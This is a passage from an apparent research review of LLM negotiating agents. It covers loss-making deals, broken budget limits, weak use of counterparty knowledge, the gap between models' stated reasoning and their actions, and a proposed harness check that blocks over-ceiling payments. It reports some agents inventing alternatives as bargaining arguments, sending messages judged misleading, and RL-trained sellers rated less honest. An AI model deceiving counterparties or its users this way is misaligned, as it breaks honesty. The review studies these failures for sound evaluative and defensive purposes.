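In the example with seller B's quote, the buyer values the item at 150 and should never pay seller A more than 105. If the item costs A 40, the two have 110 to divide. An even split means a price of 95, and B's quote doesn't lower it because it is already below 105. If the item costs A 80, an even split means a price of 115. The buyer would do better with B, so A has to come down to 105. An agent that pays 110 in this second case has ignored its outside option, but one that pays 95 in the first case may have used the option correctly, even if it would have paid the same without it.

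### Accepting deals that are worse than no deal

The simplest way to test whether an agent respects its outside option is to make that option worth nothing and see whether the agent accepts a loss. Liang and Xu (2026) did this with a simulated supply chain in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller $30, and the buyer resells it for $60. Demand is uncertain, with an average of either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. If they don't agree within ten rounds, both earn nothing.

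The instructions give each agent its profit formula and forbid it to accept a loss. They don't state the worst payment it can accept, so the agent has to work that out, much as the buyer with B's quote has to work out its ceiling of 105.

Each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated against a copy of itself. They reached 2,136 agreements in 2,160 negotiations, and in 6.5% of the agreements one side accepted an expected loss. Nearly all of these losing agreements involved the weakest models.

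| Tier | Models | Loss-making agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 0.0% |
| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 19.2% |

The rate also varied a lot among the baseline models, from 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B to 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two are the only models in the study without a reasoning mode, but they are also the oldest, so the results can't show whether reasoning or general progress explains the difference.

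Buyers took the loss in 109 of the 138 bad agreements, probably because their calculation is harder. One buyer with low demand proposed to pay $2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left "a small profit margin." At $60 each, 40 units bring in $2,400 if they all sell, so the margin was zero at best. On average only about 36 would sell, so the buyer could expect to lose $239.37. A seller needs only one multiplication to check its costs, but some sellers still got it wrong. One offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this covered its costs, which were $1,350.

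Every figure was in the prompt, so these agents didn't have to remember or look up anything. They must have failed either to compare the deal with their limit or to act on the comparison. Liang and Xu's error rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, though in both examples the agent seems to have believed that the deal was profitable.

The flagship models' perfect record comes from negotiations against copies of themselves. When Liang and Xu paired flagships from different providers in another 1,440 negotiations, only three (0.2%) ended in a loss for one side, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

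An agent can avoid losses and still bargain badly. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the seller earned an average of $131 and the buyer $1,405. The seller broke no rule, because its alternative was worth nothing. If another customer had offered it a profit of $300, accepting $131 would have been a clear mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether Qwen3-Max would have held out for more then.

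### Broken limits in older models

These errors also appeared a year earlier in models that were then among the strongest. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer had a budget and instructions to reject anything above it, while the seller had the wholesale cost and instructions not to sell for less. The table shows how often each model broke its limit, as a percentage.

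| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |

Selling below cost is the closer parallel to ignoring an outside option, because the seller would be better off with no sale. Weaker models did clearly worse on this measure. Budget breaches follow model strength less closely. o3 was the best negotiator overall, but it went over budget far more often than GPT-4o-mini, which had the lowest breach rate. Yet GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of losses in the supply-chain study. The tasks may explain this difference, since a budget check only compares two stated numbers, while the supply-chain buyer had to calculate an expected profit.

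Zhu and colleagues also varied the budget. At the lowest level, 80% of the wholesale cost, no price could satisfy both sides, so the agents should have walked away. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost at a rate of almost 18.5% in this condition. Even o4-mini, which never sold below cost at higher budgets, sometimes did so here.

When buyers had the highest budget, 120% of the retail price, some paid more than the retail price stated in their instructions. In the conversations examined, this often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget. The buyer revealed it, the seller raised its price toward that figure, and the buyer accepted without objecting. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini avoided this error, but the other four models made it at least occasionally.

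Agents with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, and the gap between the best and worst budget levels was nearly 9 percentage points. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. The rest suggests that some agents treated their budget as the target and stopped bargaining once the price fell below it.

### Knowing what the other side wants

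Refusing bad deals only protects an agent from losses. An agent that knows something about the other side should also be able to get a better deal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this with a car sale in which the buyer and seller had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery date, color and warranty. Each agent had private priorities, and in some conditions one or both also received a ranked list of the other's.

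The Salesforce researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition, with the model Qwen3-235B on both sides. They scored each deal for each agent from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal deal).

| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
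| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller the buyer's list helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error and could be noise, so it is safer to conclude that the information didn't help the seller than that it hurt.

These averages appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, the informed seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31, and the buyer's average barely changes. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, failed negotiations did not rise in this way. The buyer gained 0.070 when only the seller had a list, and the seller again gained nothing.

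The agents had understood the lists. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers correctly identified the seller's main priorities in their reasoning text more than 70% of the time. One buyer began by noting that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service but cared little about the down payment, so the buyer could push for better terms there.

The agents seldom turned this knowledge into good trades. A seller who offers the warranty the buyer wants should ask for something in return, such as a higher price. Cosentino and colleagues checked whether agents who made a concession also proposed better terms on their own top priorities in the same offer. On average, those terms stayed about the same or got worse. Prices for sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior differed by less than $1,000 on average from prices for sellers who got their way.

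The instructions may have encouraged some of this generosity. They said "Making a deal is important!" and told agents in the late rounds to accept anything better than walking away. But they also told informed agents never to give away anything the other side valued without getting something back. The instructions alone can't explain the sellers' behavior, because buyers and sellers had the same general instructions, yet Qwen3-235B tended to hold back as a buyer and give way as a seller.

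Cosentino and colleagues also tried a remedy in which each agent had to write down, before every offer, a term to give up, a term to demand in return and the resulting package. When both sides were informed, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and brought the deals no closer to an efficient outcome, meaning one that neither side could improve without hurting the other. The changes in the two sides' scores were small enough to be due to chance.

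In one example, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller replied by offering free accessories if the trade-in value went back to $5,000. Each offer made sense by itself, but the seller's demand canceled the buyer's. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents can state a trade but can't plan a series of trades that respond to the other side.

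That fits the example, but the test could have missed a benefit to one side. Both agents had to use the template, so if it made them both bargain harder, the effects on their scores could have canceled out. Giving the template to only one side would show whether it helps the agent that uses it.

### Knowing the other side's outside option

A buyer who knows the seller's outside option knows the lowest price the seller should accept. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested whether agents can profit from this knowledge. In their example, a buyer can buy a bag of rice on the open market for $2.00, and a seller can sell it there for $1.00. Any price in between leaves both better off than trading on the market.

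In each round, both agents send a message and name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they have no deal after six rounds, both score zero. The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit. An uninformed agent knew only the range it fell in, such as $1.20 to $2.10.

Standard theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of the gain, though that prediction comes from related games with somewhat different rules. The opposite happened with all five models. The table shows the share of the available gain that went to the agent that did *not* know the other's limit.

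| Model | Uninformed buyer | Uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Uninformed agents opened with much tougher offers. In about two-thirds of negotiations, the other side would have lost money by accepting their opening price, compared with 5–7% when both sides were informed. The informed agents then gave way. Their final offers were worse for themselves than when both sides were informed, by 13% of the available gain for sellers and 21% for buyers. On the bag of rice, that is 13 and 21 cents out of a dollar.

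Giving way can be reasonable, because the informed agent knows that a profitable deal exists and that both sides would lose it if neither gave ground. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness can be an advantage in bargaining. But the uninformed agent also gets nothing if the talks fail, and these agents came down a long way from their opening prices. Deals took between two and five of the six rounds on average, so the informed side could often have waited at least one more round.

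The informed agents used what they knew in their messages. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller could have gone as low as $1.29 but presented $1.95 as a fair price. A separate model judged the informed agents' messages to be misleading on average. But their offers were still soft, and the offers seem to have mattered more than the messages. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed buyer kept about half of its advantage and the uninformed seller kept most of its own.

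The experiment has several limits. Each model played only against itself, the ten products were all cheap, and the two Claude models ran without extended reasoning. Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model that the team used for its training experiments, didn't show the effect.

### Opponents trained to win

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to bargain using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score. The score was the agent's own share of the gain, or zero if there was no deal. They trained some versions as buyers and some as sellers, bargaining against an untrained copy of the model with a fixed strategy.

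In the conditions they had trained for, trained buyers moved the price in their favor by about 45% of the available gain, and trained sellers by 35% or 47%, depending on the training algorithm. With the more aggressive algorithm, the seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, which in the rice example is like paying $2.025 for something the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00. The untrained buyer's average result in completed deals fell from 63% of the gain to a loss of 3%, even though its limit was in its prompt.

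Many buyers did refuse, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 28 percentage points. Conversation seems to have made the others more willing to accept. Without the messages, this seller's deal rate in the same condition dropped from 76% to 30%. The judge also rated the trained sellers as less honest, although nothing in the score rewarded deception.

The team trained another version to bargain against itself, learning both roles at once. Prices shifted in the seller's favor instead of settling on an even split, fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of what was available.

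An agent that respects its limit against ordinary opponents may therefore break it against an opponent that has learned to push past it. These buyers were small models with reasoning turned off, so the result doesn't predict how a flagship model would do, and the supply-chain study didn't test its flagship models against trained opponents.

### Strong and weak alternatives

These experiments kept each side's outside options fixed or drew them at random. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) deliberately varied how strong those options were. It used a house sale with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer would pay up to $235,000, and the seller would accept $225,000 or more. The paper compared four small OpenAI models with human negotiators from an earlier study.

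In the basic version, the median price for people was $230,000, halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits. For GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini it was $225,000, the seller's minimum. One likely reason is that sellers often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions, which gave the buyer no reason to offer more. Some agents also invented alternatives. o4-mini did so 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people. These models can evidently use an alternative as an argument, but they might not treat a real one as a limit.

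The researchers then rewrote the instructions to make one side strong or weak. A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from and was in no hurry. A weak buyer had young children, a spouse who wanted to move as soon as possible, and no other leads. The table gives the median price in thousands of dollars when the agents also received a description of the house and recent sales nearby.

| Model | Strong buyer | Weak buyer | Strong seller | Weak seller |
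|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 230.0 | 233.8 | 232.5 | 232.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 235.0 | 233.8 | 226.3 | 235.0 |

Strong buyers should pay less than weak ones, and strong sellers should get more. Only GPT-4.1-mini's buyers followed this pattern. o4-mini's weak sellers got almost $9,000 more than its strong ones. Without the description, GPT-4.1-nano's strong buyers paid less than its weak ones, but most of the other models' medians stayed at $225,000 whatever the situation.

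Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignore their bargaining strength. The outside option principle calls for more caution, because the instructions give no firm price for the other houses, so we can't tell whether those alternatives should have affected the deal. The strong and weak versions also differ in time pressure. An impatient party should settle for less even when its outside option is irrelevant, so the flat prices still look like a failure, but not necessarily a failure to use alternatives. The instructions also give the buyer a target price of $225,000, which may be why so many deals ended there.

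A firm quote on an identical house would make a cleaner test. An even split gives a price of $230,000, so a quote of $232,000 should not affect the price, but a quote of $227,000 should lower it to $227,000. An agent that still paid $230,000 with the lower quote would be ignoring its outside option.

Newer models do respond to bargaining strength when the instructions express it as a number. In the supply-chain study, each agent knew how much value both sides lost per round of delay. The buyer got 40% of the gain when it was much less patient than the seller, and 71% when the positions were reversed. Theory predicted about 13% and 91%, so its share moved in the right direction but by only about two-fifths of the predicted amount. This test varied patience and kept outside options at zero, but it suggests that a developer should tell an agent the price of its alternative, not just that it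 has a good one.

### Whether agents prefer a bad deal to no deal

High agreement rates in two studies don't show that agents are unwilling to walk away, because every negotiation had room for a deal that benefited both sides, so agreeing was the right outcome. The rate was 98.9% in the supply-chain study and at least 97.5% in every condition for the untrained models in *Used Car Salesbots?*. For the same reason, the rarity of refusals in the year-long shop simulation doesn't show that agents are unwilling to walk away.

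An experiment can show a preference for agreement only if some of its negotiations have no acceptable deal. The consumer-market study met that condition at its lowest budget, where some sellers accepted a loss. Weaker buyers, especially Qwen2.5-7B, often neither accepted the seller's final price nor left, but kept asking for a discount until they reached the 30-round limit. This wastes time but does the user little other harm, unless a rival quote expires in the meantime.

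Agents made the opposite error in the car negotiations. Any deal within both sides' permitted ranges was better than walking away, and the instructions urged the agents to agree, but 12–22% of Qwen3-235B's negotiations still failed. A general eagerness to agree can't explain these failures. It may well exist in some settings, since Liang and Xu cite an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language-model agents were more inclined to agree than people. But the evidence overall suggests that agents misjudge when to walk away in both directions.

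### What improves with stronger models

Stronger models have largely stopped accepting deals that are worse than no deal, at least when the prompt contains everything they need to recognize one. On the same supply-chain task, the rate of accepting such deals fell from 36.2% with GPT-4o-mini to zero with GPT-5.2. Flagship models have not been tested on the harder version, in which the worst acceptable offer depends on a rival quote from many turns earlier.

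Newer and larger models show no comparable improvement in using knowledge of the other side's limit. The uninformed buyer's share fell from 66% with GPT-5.2 to 59% with the newer GPT-5.5, which is closer to what theory predicts, but the uninformed seller's share rose from 62% to 67%. The small Qwen3.5-9B gave away no more than the much larger Claude models. The only results on knowledge of the other side's priorities come from two open-weight models from 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are the newest models in any of these negotiations, and both companies have since released stronger ones.

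Stronger models tend to get better deals within the same family. GPT-5.2 kept 65% of the gain when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept only 48% when it sold to GPT-5.2. Across providers, strength predicted results poorly. Qwen3-Max, a flagship, kept only 27% when it sold to the other two.

One possible reason for the uneven progress is that an agent can check for a loss by itself. It has the figures, and the calculation has a right answer, so a model that reasons more carefully will make fewer mistakes. Better arithmetic doesn't help an agent much in profiting from the other side's known limit, because the agent has to hold firm through objections without knowing whether the other side will give in.

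## Correct reasoning followed by the wrong action

A buying agent can correctly work out the most it should pay and then pay more. For example, it might write in its reasoning that B's quote limits it to 105, then accept 118. Better memory or arithmetic would not have prevented this purchase. The knowing-doing gap is researchers' term for the difference between how often a model states the right choice and how often it makes that choice.

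Measuring the gap between reasoning and action requires scoring both what the model concluded and what it did for the same decision. The ignore rates in the MERIT memory benchmark measure only the action, because an agent that didn't issue the $55 refund may never have concluded that $55 was the right amount. At least four teams have tried to measure both, though in games and tool-use tasks, not in purchases.

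### Buttons that a model ranked first but didn't press

The best-known measurement comes from *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, April 2025), which used a standard test called a multi-armed bandit. The model chooses among colored buttons. Each press gives a random reward, and each button has its own average reward, which the model isn't told. With only 50 presses, the model has to balance using the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

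A common rule for this problem, called the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button a score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln n / k).

Here n is the total number of presses and k is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The second term is large for rarely pressed buttons and infinite for untried ones. A player who always presses the button with the highest score therefore tries every button once before repeating any.

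Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2024, to write down this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted the model as knowing the answer if the button it scored highest also had the highest correct score, even if its arithmetic was slightly off. They then checked which button it pressed. The table gives the results from the revised version of the paper, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2026), as percentages of all decisions.

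| Model's calculation | Pressed the top-scoring button | Pressed the best button already tried | Pressed another button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct leader | 21.6 | 58.1 | 10.6 |
| Wrong leader | 0.6 | 7.2 | 2.0 |

The first row adds up to about 90%, although the reported share of correct calculations is 87% in the main text and 89% in an appendix. After a correct calculation, the model pressed the top-scoring button only 24% of the time.

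One published transcript suggests that the model went wrong when it compared the buttons' scores. After 11 presses, it had tried only the blue and green buttons. It gave blue a UCB score of 1.17 and green 1.47, and correctly gave every other button an infinite score. It then wrote, "The button with the highest UCB value is green," and pressed green. The formula should give 1.58 for blue and 1.62 for green, but these errors didn't change the correct choice, because any untried button scores higher than both.

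In this case, the model drew the wrong conclusion from the right scores and acted on it, rather than acting against its own conclusion. A buyer does the same if it writes down a ceiling of 105, writes that 118 is acceptable, and pays 118. Because the scoring checks only the numbers, a false comparison after them counts as a failure to act on correct reasoning. The published rates don't show how many failures were of this kind.

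Most of the failures also involve passing over an untried button. The best button already tried can differ from the top-scoring button only while some button is still untried, so the model made this mistake after 64% of its correct calculations. The 3,200 decisions come from 64 runs and are far from independent, because a model that avoids a button for a whole run repeats the same mistake at every step.

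Stronger wording didn't help, even when it included a hint that infinite scores always win. But when Schmied and colleagues had the model try every button once at the start, it performed nearly as well as the UCB rule.

This bias might help a buyer that already has B's quote. A model that sticks to the best option it knows would choose 100 over 118. The same model would do worse at asking new sellers for quotes, because that is more like pressing an untried button.

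### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning, pressed a button and received its payout as their score. After 30,000 training updates, the share of buttons the 2B model tried had risen by about 12 percentage points, and it earned more. Giving it an extra point during training whenever it pressed an untried button raised that share from 50% to 70%. Results for the 9B model were mixed, and in one setup it did worse after training, perhaps because 50 presses are too few for exploration to improve the score.

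Training also weakened the 2B model's habit of repeating a frequent past choice even though another had paid more. When the history repeated one button many times, the untrained model pressed that button again in 96% of cases overall, compared with 14% for the 27B model. This habit would be harmful in a buying agent, which might keep paying 118 simply because its records contain many orders at 118. With up to ten repetitions, training cut the rate from 70% to 35%, but the rate stayed high when there were many more.

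These gains don't show that training closes the knowing-doing gap. Schmied and colleagues describe training as narrowing the gap, but they measured it only in the untrained 27B model, because the smaller models had trouble calculating the scores. For the trained models, they report how much the models explored and earned, but not how often the models acted on a correct calculation.

Good choices also don't require correct written reasoning. In another experiment, a model trained to imitate a program that follows the UCB rule performed about as well as the program, whether or not the training examples included the calculations.

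### Beliefs that didn't determine the move

A model that answers without writing any reasoning may still have useful information in its internal states. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests whether models use that information. In one game, the model and an opponent choose A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt gives the points for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from earlier rounds.

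Suppose playing A earns the model 4 points if the opponent plays A and 8 if the opponent plays B, while playing B earns 6 either way. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, playing A earns an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2 points, so the model should play B.

Sobotka and colleagues estimated the model's belief about the opponent in two ways. They asked the model for the opponent's probabilities in a separate query, and they trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts those probabilities from the numbers inside the network just before it answers. They then calculated the best move under each estimate and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play.

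Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b were tested on 1,000 games. In about 95% of them, acting on the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. That figure exaggerates the problem because it compares a definite choice with the model's probabilities for A and B, so a model that gives the better letter a 97% chance still earns slightly less.

On a scale where random play earns 100 points and perfect play earns 200, Llama 3.1 70B earned about 134 on average. It would have earned about 198 if it had acted on the belief that the probe found. The models would also have earned more by acting on the beliefs they stated.

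Much of the loss seems to arise after the model forms its belief. When Sobotka and colleagues put the probe's estimate into the prompt in words, the models changed their choices considerably but didn't consistently earn more. The models also favored the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the better choice, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. About half of all randomly generated games of this kind have one letter that pays more whatever the opponent does, so the model can play them well without a belief about the opponent.

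The prompt told the models to answer with a single letter, so they had to compare the payoffs without writing anything down. The finding may therefore reflect difficulty with the calculation more than a failure to act on the answer. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, largely closed the gap in games with two actions, but the gap returned in games with three.

### Decisions that form during reasoning

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed gpt-oss-20b's decisions as it wrote its reasoning. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a single 9-by-9 maze drawn in text, and it saw the whole maze before every move. In three of their examples, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to move that way.

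To measure such inconsistencies, they used a probe to estimate the agent's "belief" about where it was. They then calculated how far the expected value of each move the agent made fell below that of the best move under that belief. This gap averaged 0.467 when they forced the model to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In positions that the probe had not seen in training, the gap fell from 0.316 without reasoning to 0.199 with it.

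A drop of about 40% is substantial, but it depends on a weak estimate of what the agent valued. Okcu and colleagues inferred these values from the agent's moves, and the resulting formula correctly predicted only 29% of new moves made without reasoning and 45% of those made after reasoning. Guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. If the estimated values are wrong, the agent's moves will look inconsistent with its beliefs even when they aren't. Part of the drop may therefore come from the formula fitting the agent's moves better after reasoning.

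Their results on timing don't depend on these value estimates. They made the model choose a move immediately at many points in its reasoning, and they define the commitment point as the point after which this forced choice no longer changes. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The preferred move changed six times on average before the commitment point. In 753 decisions, the text also stated a clear commitment to a move, but the forced choice had almost always settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

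In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a best move to a worse one, it kept answering all six questions about its current situation in the maze correctly. The final forced choice matched the actual move in every decision, so these errors were not last-second slips. Similarly, a buying agent might be able to state B's quote correctly throughout its reasoning and still come to prefer paying 118.

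### Editing the reasoning and the internal states

Okcu and colleagues also tested what could change a decision. They showed the model one maze position, followed by the start of its reasoning from a different position where it had chosen another direction. The model then gave the direction it had chosen in the other position an average probability of 60–67%, compared with 13–17% for the direction it had originally chosen in the position shown.

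Adding a single sentence asserting that the second-choice move was correct could switch the model's preference. It always did so when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and it did so 62.5% of the time at probabilities of 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

Editing the network's internal states had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues made their edits where a probe could measure how settled the decision was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern of the same strength. Replacing the entire state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with one from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases. Other edits might work better, but these results show that being able to read a decision with a probe doesn't guarantee control over it.

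This suggests that one mistaken sentence in a buying agent's reasoning, such as "118 is acceptable", could outweigh a correct ceiling a few lines earlier. The same sentence might not have that effect in a seller's message, because Okcu and colleagues inserted theirs into the model's own reasoning, and a model may treat a seller's claim with more suspicion.

### Naming a tool and using it

An agent may say that it needs to look up B's quote and then accept 118 without doing so. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks for a similar mismatch between words and actions. In one setting, they asked the model which tools a task required without letting it carry out the task. In the other, they recorded which tools the model used when it worked on the task normally.

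The "knowing" score is based on the tools the model named, and the "acting" score on those it used. Each score is the number of tools on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on either. If a task needs a price lookup and a calculator, and the model uses the lookup and a translator, it scores one-third. If the task needs no tools, the model scores 1 for using none and 0 otherwise. The table gives average scores out of 100.

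| Model | Knowing, tools needed | Acting, tools needed | Knowing, none needed | Acting, none needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, standard | 98.7 | 57.3 | 8.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 97.7 | 97.2 | 24.6 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, standard | 98.9 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 98.9 | 95.9 | 40.0 | 22.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 98.9 | 92.6 | 29.2 | 23.0 |
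| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 98.4 | 96.2 | 44.7 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 | 96.6 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 58.5 |

On tasks that needed tools, the gap was 41.5 points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and only 0.5 for the reasoning version. The gap shrank less in the other two pairs, from about 6 points to 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from about 4 to 3 for Qwen3.5-397B. DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, still had a gap of almost 43 points.

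The standard Qwen3-235B's score of 98.7 also overstates what it knew. The model named tools for nearly every task, which guarantees a high score when tools are needed, but it scored only 8.0 for knowing when they weren't. GPT-5 shows the knowing-doing gap more clearly. When asked, it distinguished the two kinds of task very well, but it still used tools in 41% of the tasks that needed none.

Reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at saying when it needed no tools but more likely to use them anyway. On those tasks, the gap between what it said and what it did grew from 6 points to 30. This may not be a serious fault, because its share of correct results on the same tasks rose from 88% to 96%. For a buying agent, checking B's quote unnecessarily usually does much less harm than failing to check it when needed.

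### How far longer reasoning helps

Reasoning before acting seems to help most when the model needs space to work something out. The Gemma 2 models tried only about a quarter of the ten buttons without written reasoning, but the 9B and 27B models tried about 65% with it. When Schmied and colleagues doubled the 2B model's limit from 256 to 512 tokens during training, it performed as well as the trained 9B model. A limit of 16 or 64 tokens was too short for useful reasoning.

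Giving a model more tokens for reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will act on its result. In the test of knowing and doing, Gemma 2 27B had up to 2,048 tokens for each decision and still didn't choose the top-scoring button after three-quarters of its correct calculations. In the maze, about half of the reasoning usually came after the choice had settled. The chance that the preferred move would change by the next check fell from 13% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 2% in the last. Longer reasoning may add little if a model settles on its choice early.

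A buyer with B's quote only needs to add 5 to 100 and compare the result with 118, which takes very few tokens. If a reasoning model still pays 118, giving it more tokens to reason with is unlikely to help. Reasoning is more likely to help when the calculation is harder, as it was for the buyers in the supply-chain study.

The gap between knowing and acting persists in newer models. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 98.0 for knowing and 93.9 for acting on tasks that needed tools. On tasks that didn't need tools, it scored 68.1 for knowing and 32.7 for acting.

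### Whether written reasoning drives the action

Some researchers doubt that a model's written reasoning reveals why it acts. Sobotka and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models can give plausible explanations that have no causal connection to their internal computation. Gemma 2 27B may have written out the UCB scores because the prompt asked for them, while something else determined which button it pressed. The correct scores would then show that it could calculate them, but not that it planned to act on the result.

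In the maze experiments, changing the reasoning text often changed the model's move, so the text had some influence. But the model's choice also tended to settle well before it announced a move. Both results can be true if the earlier reasoning shapes the choice and the later text mostly reports it. A developer who finds "my ceiling is 105" in an agent's reasoning therefore can't assume that the next offer will stay within that limit.

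### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a similar formula directly on the information in the prompt. It was nearly as accurate as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A. In the game where they measured the lost payoff, the probe may therefore have done little more than count the opponent's past moves, which the model could read in its prompt.

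Sobotka and colleagues reply that their payoff comparison doesn't depend on how the model uses the information. If the model has accurate information when it chooses and could have earned more by acting on it, it has failed to turn that information into a good action. This is a fair defense of the result, but it makes "knowing" a very weak requirement, because a quote anywhere in the context window would count as known even if it had no effect on the agent's reasoning.

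Their other tests suggest that what the probe found had only limited influence on the model's play. Changing the internal states to represent a different opponent moved the model's play in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In another experiment, the larger models chose the best move most often in the version where the opponent's type was hardest to detect with a probe. The results for stated beliefs are more convincing evidence of a knowing-doing gap, because the model itself gave the estimate. But it did so in a separate query, so it may not have made the same estimate when choosing its move.

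### Applying the results to purchases

This gap could be smaller in purchases than in these tasks, because comparing 105 with 118 is easier than calculating UCB scores, and an agent that writes a counteroffer doesn't have to choose between arbitrary letters. But it could also be larger, because nobody in the button and maze tasks tries to persuade the agent. A seller can call 118 a special price or claim that other buyers are waiting, and the agent may have to hold to its ceiling over many messages. None of the four teams asked an agent for the highest price it should accept and then observed what it paid.

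The negotiation studies contain some similar cases, but they are ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol told Ridge Express that a bid was final and then paid more, but negotiators often call a bid final as a tactic, so the model may never have concluded that the bid was its limit. The informed agents in the car negotiations knew the other side's priorities but hadn't necessarily worked out the right offer.

In the two losing offers quoted from the supply-chain study, the agents miscalculated and then acted consistently with their reasoning. An agent that calculates the correct ceiling and then pays more has a different problem and would need a different remedy, but none of these examples clearly shows that happening.

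## Memory design, prompts and checks at the moment of decision

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change what the surrounding software stores, what it adds to the prompt, and which of the agent's actions it carries out. Each change helps at a different step. A saved note preserves B's quote when the context is trimmed, but it doesn't help an agent that never opens the note. An automatic reminder puts the quote in the prompt, but the agent may still compare 118 with the wrong number. An agent that works out a ceiling of 105 and then pays 118 needs a check that blocks the payment.

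### A record of live quotes

The following untested design illustrates how to cover all four steps. The harness keeps a table outside the context window, with a row for each seller and item. Each row holds the price, the minimum order, the cost of switching to that seller, the expiry date and a link to the seller's original message.

1. When a supplier's message contains a quote, a model extracts the details and ordinary code writes them to the table. A new quote from the same seller for the same item overwrites the old one, which moves to a separate price history.
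2. Whenever the agent tries to accept an offer or make a bid, the harness reads the table first. Bids need the check too, because the seller might accept them.
3. Code adds the switching cost to each live quote and takes the lowest total, or the item's value to the buyer if that is lower. This is the ceiling.
4. If the price is above the ceiling, the harness holds the message back and tells the agent why.

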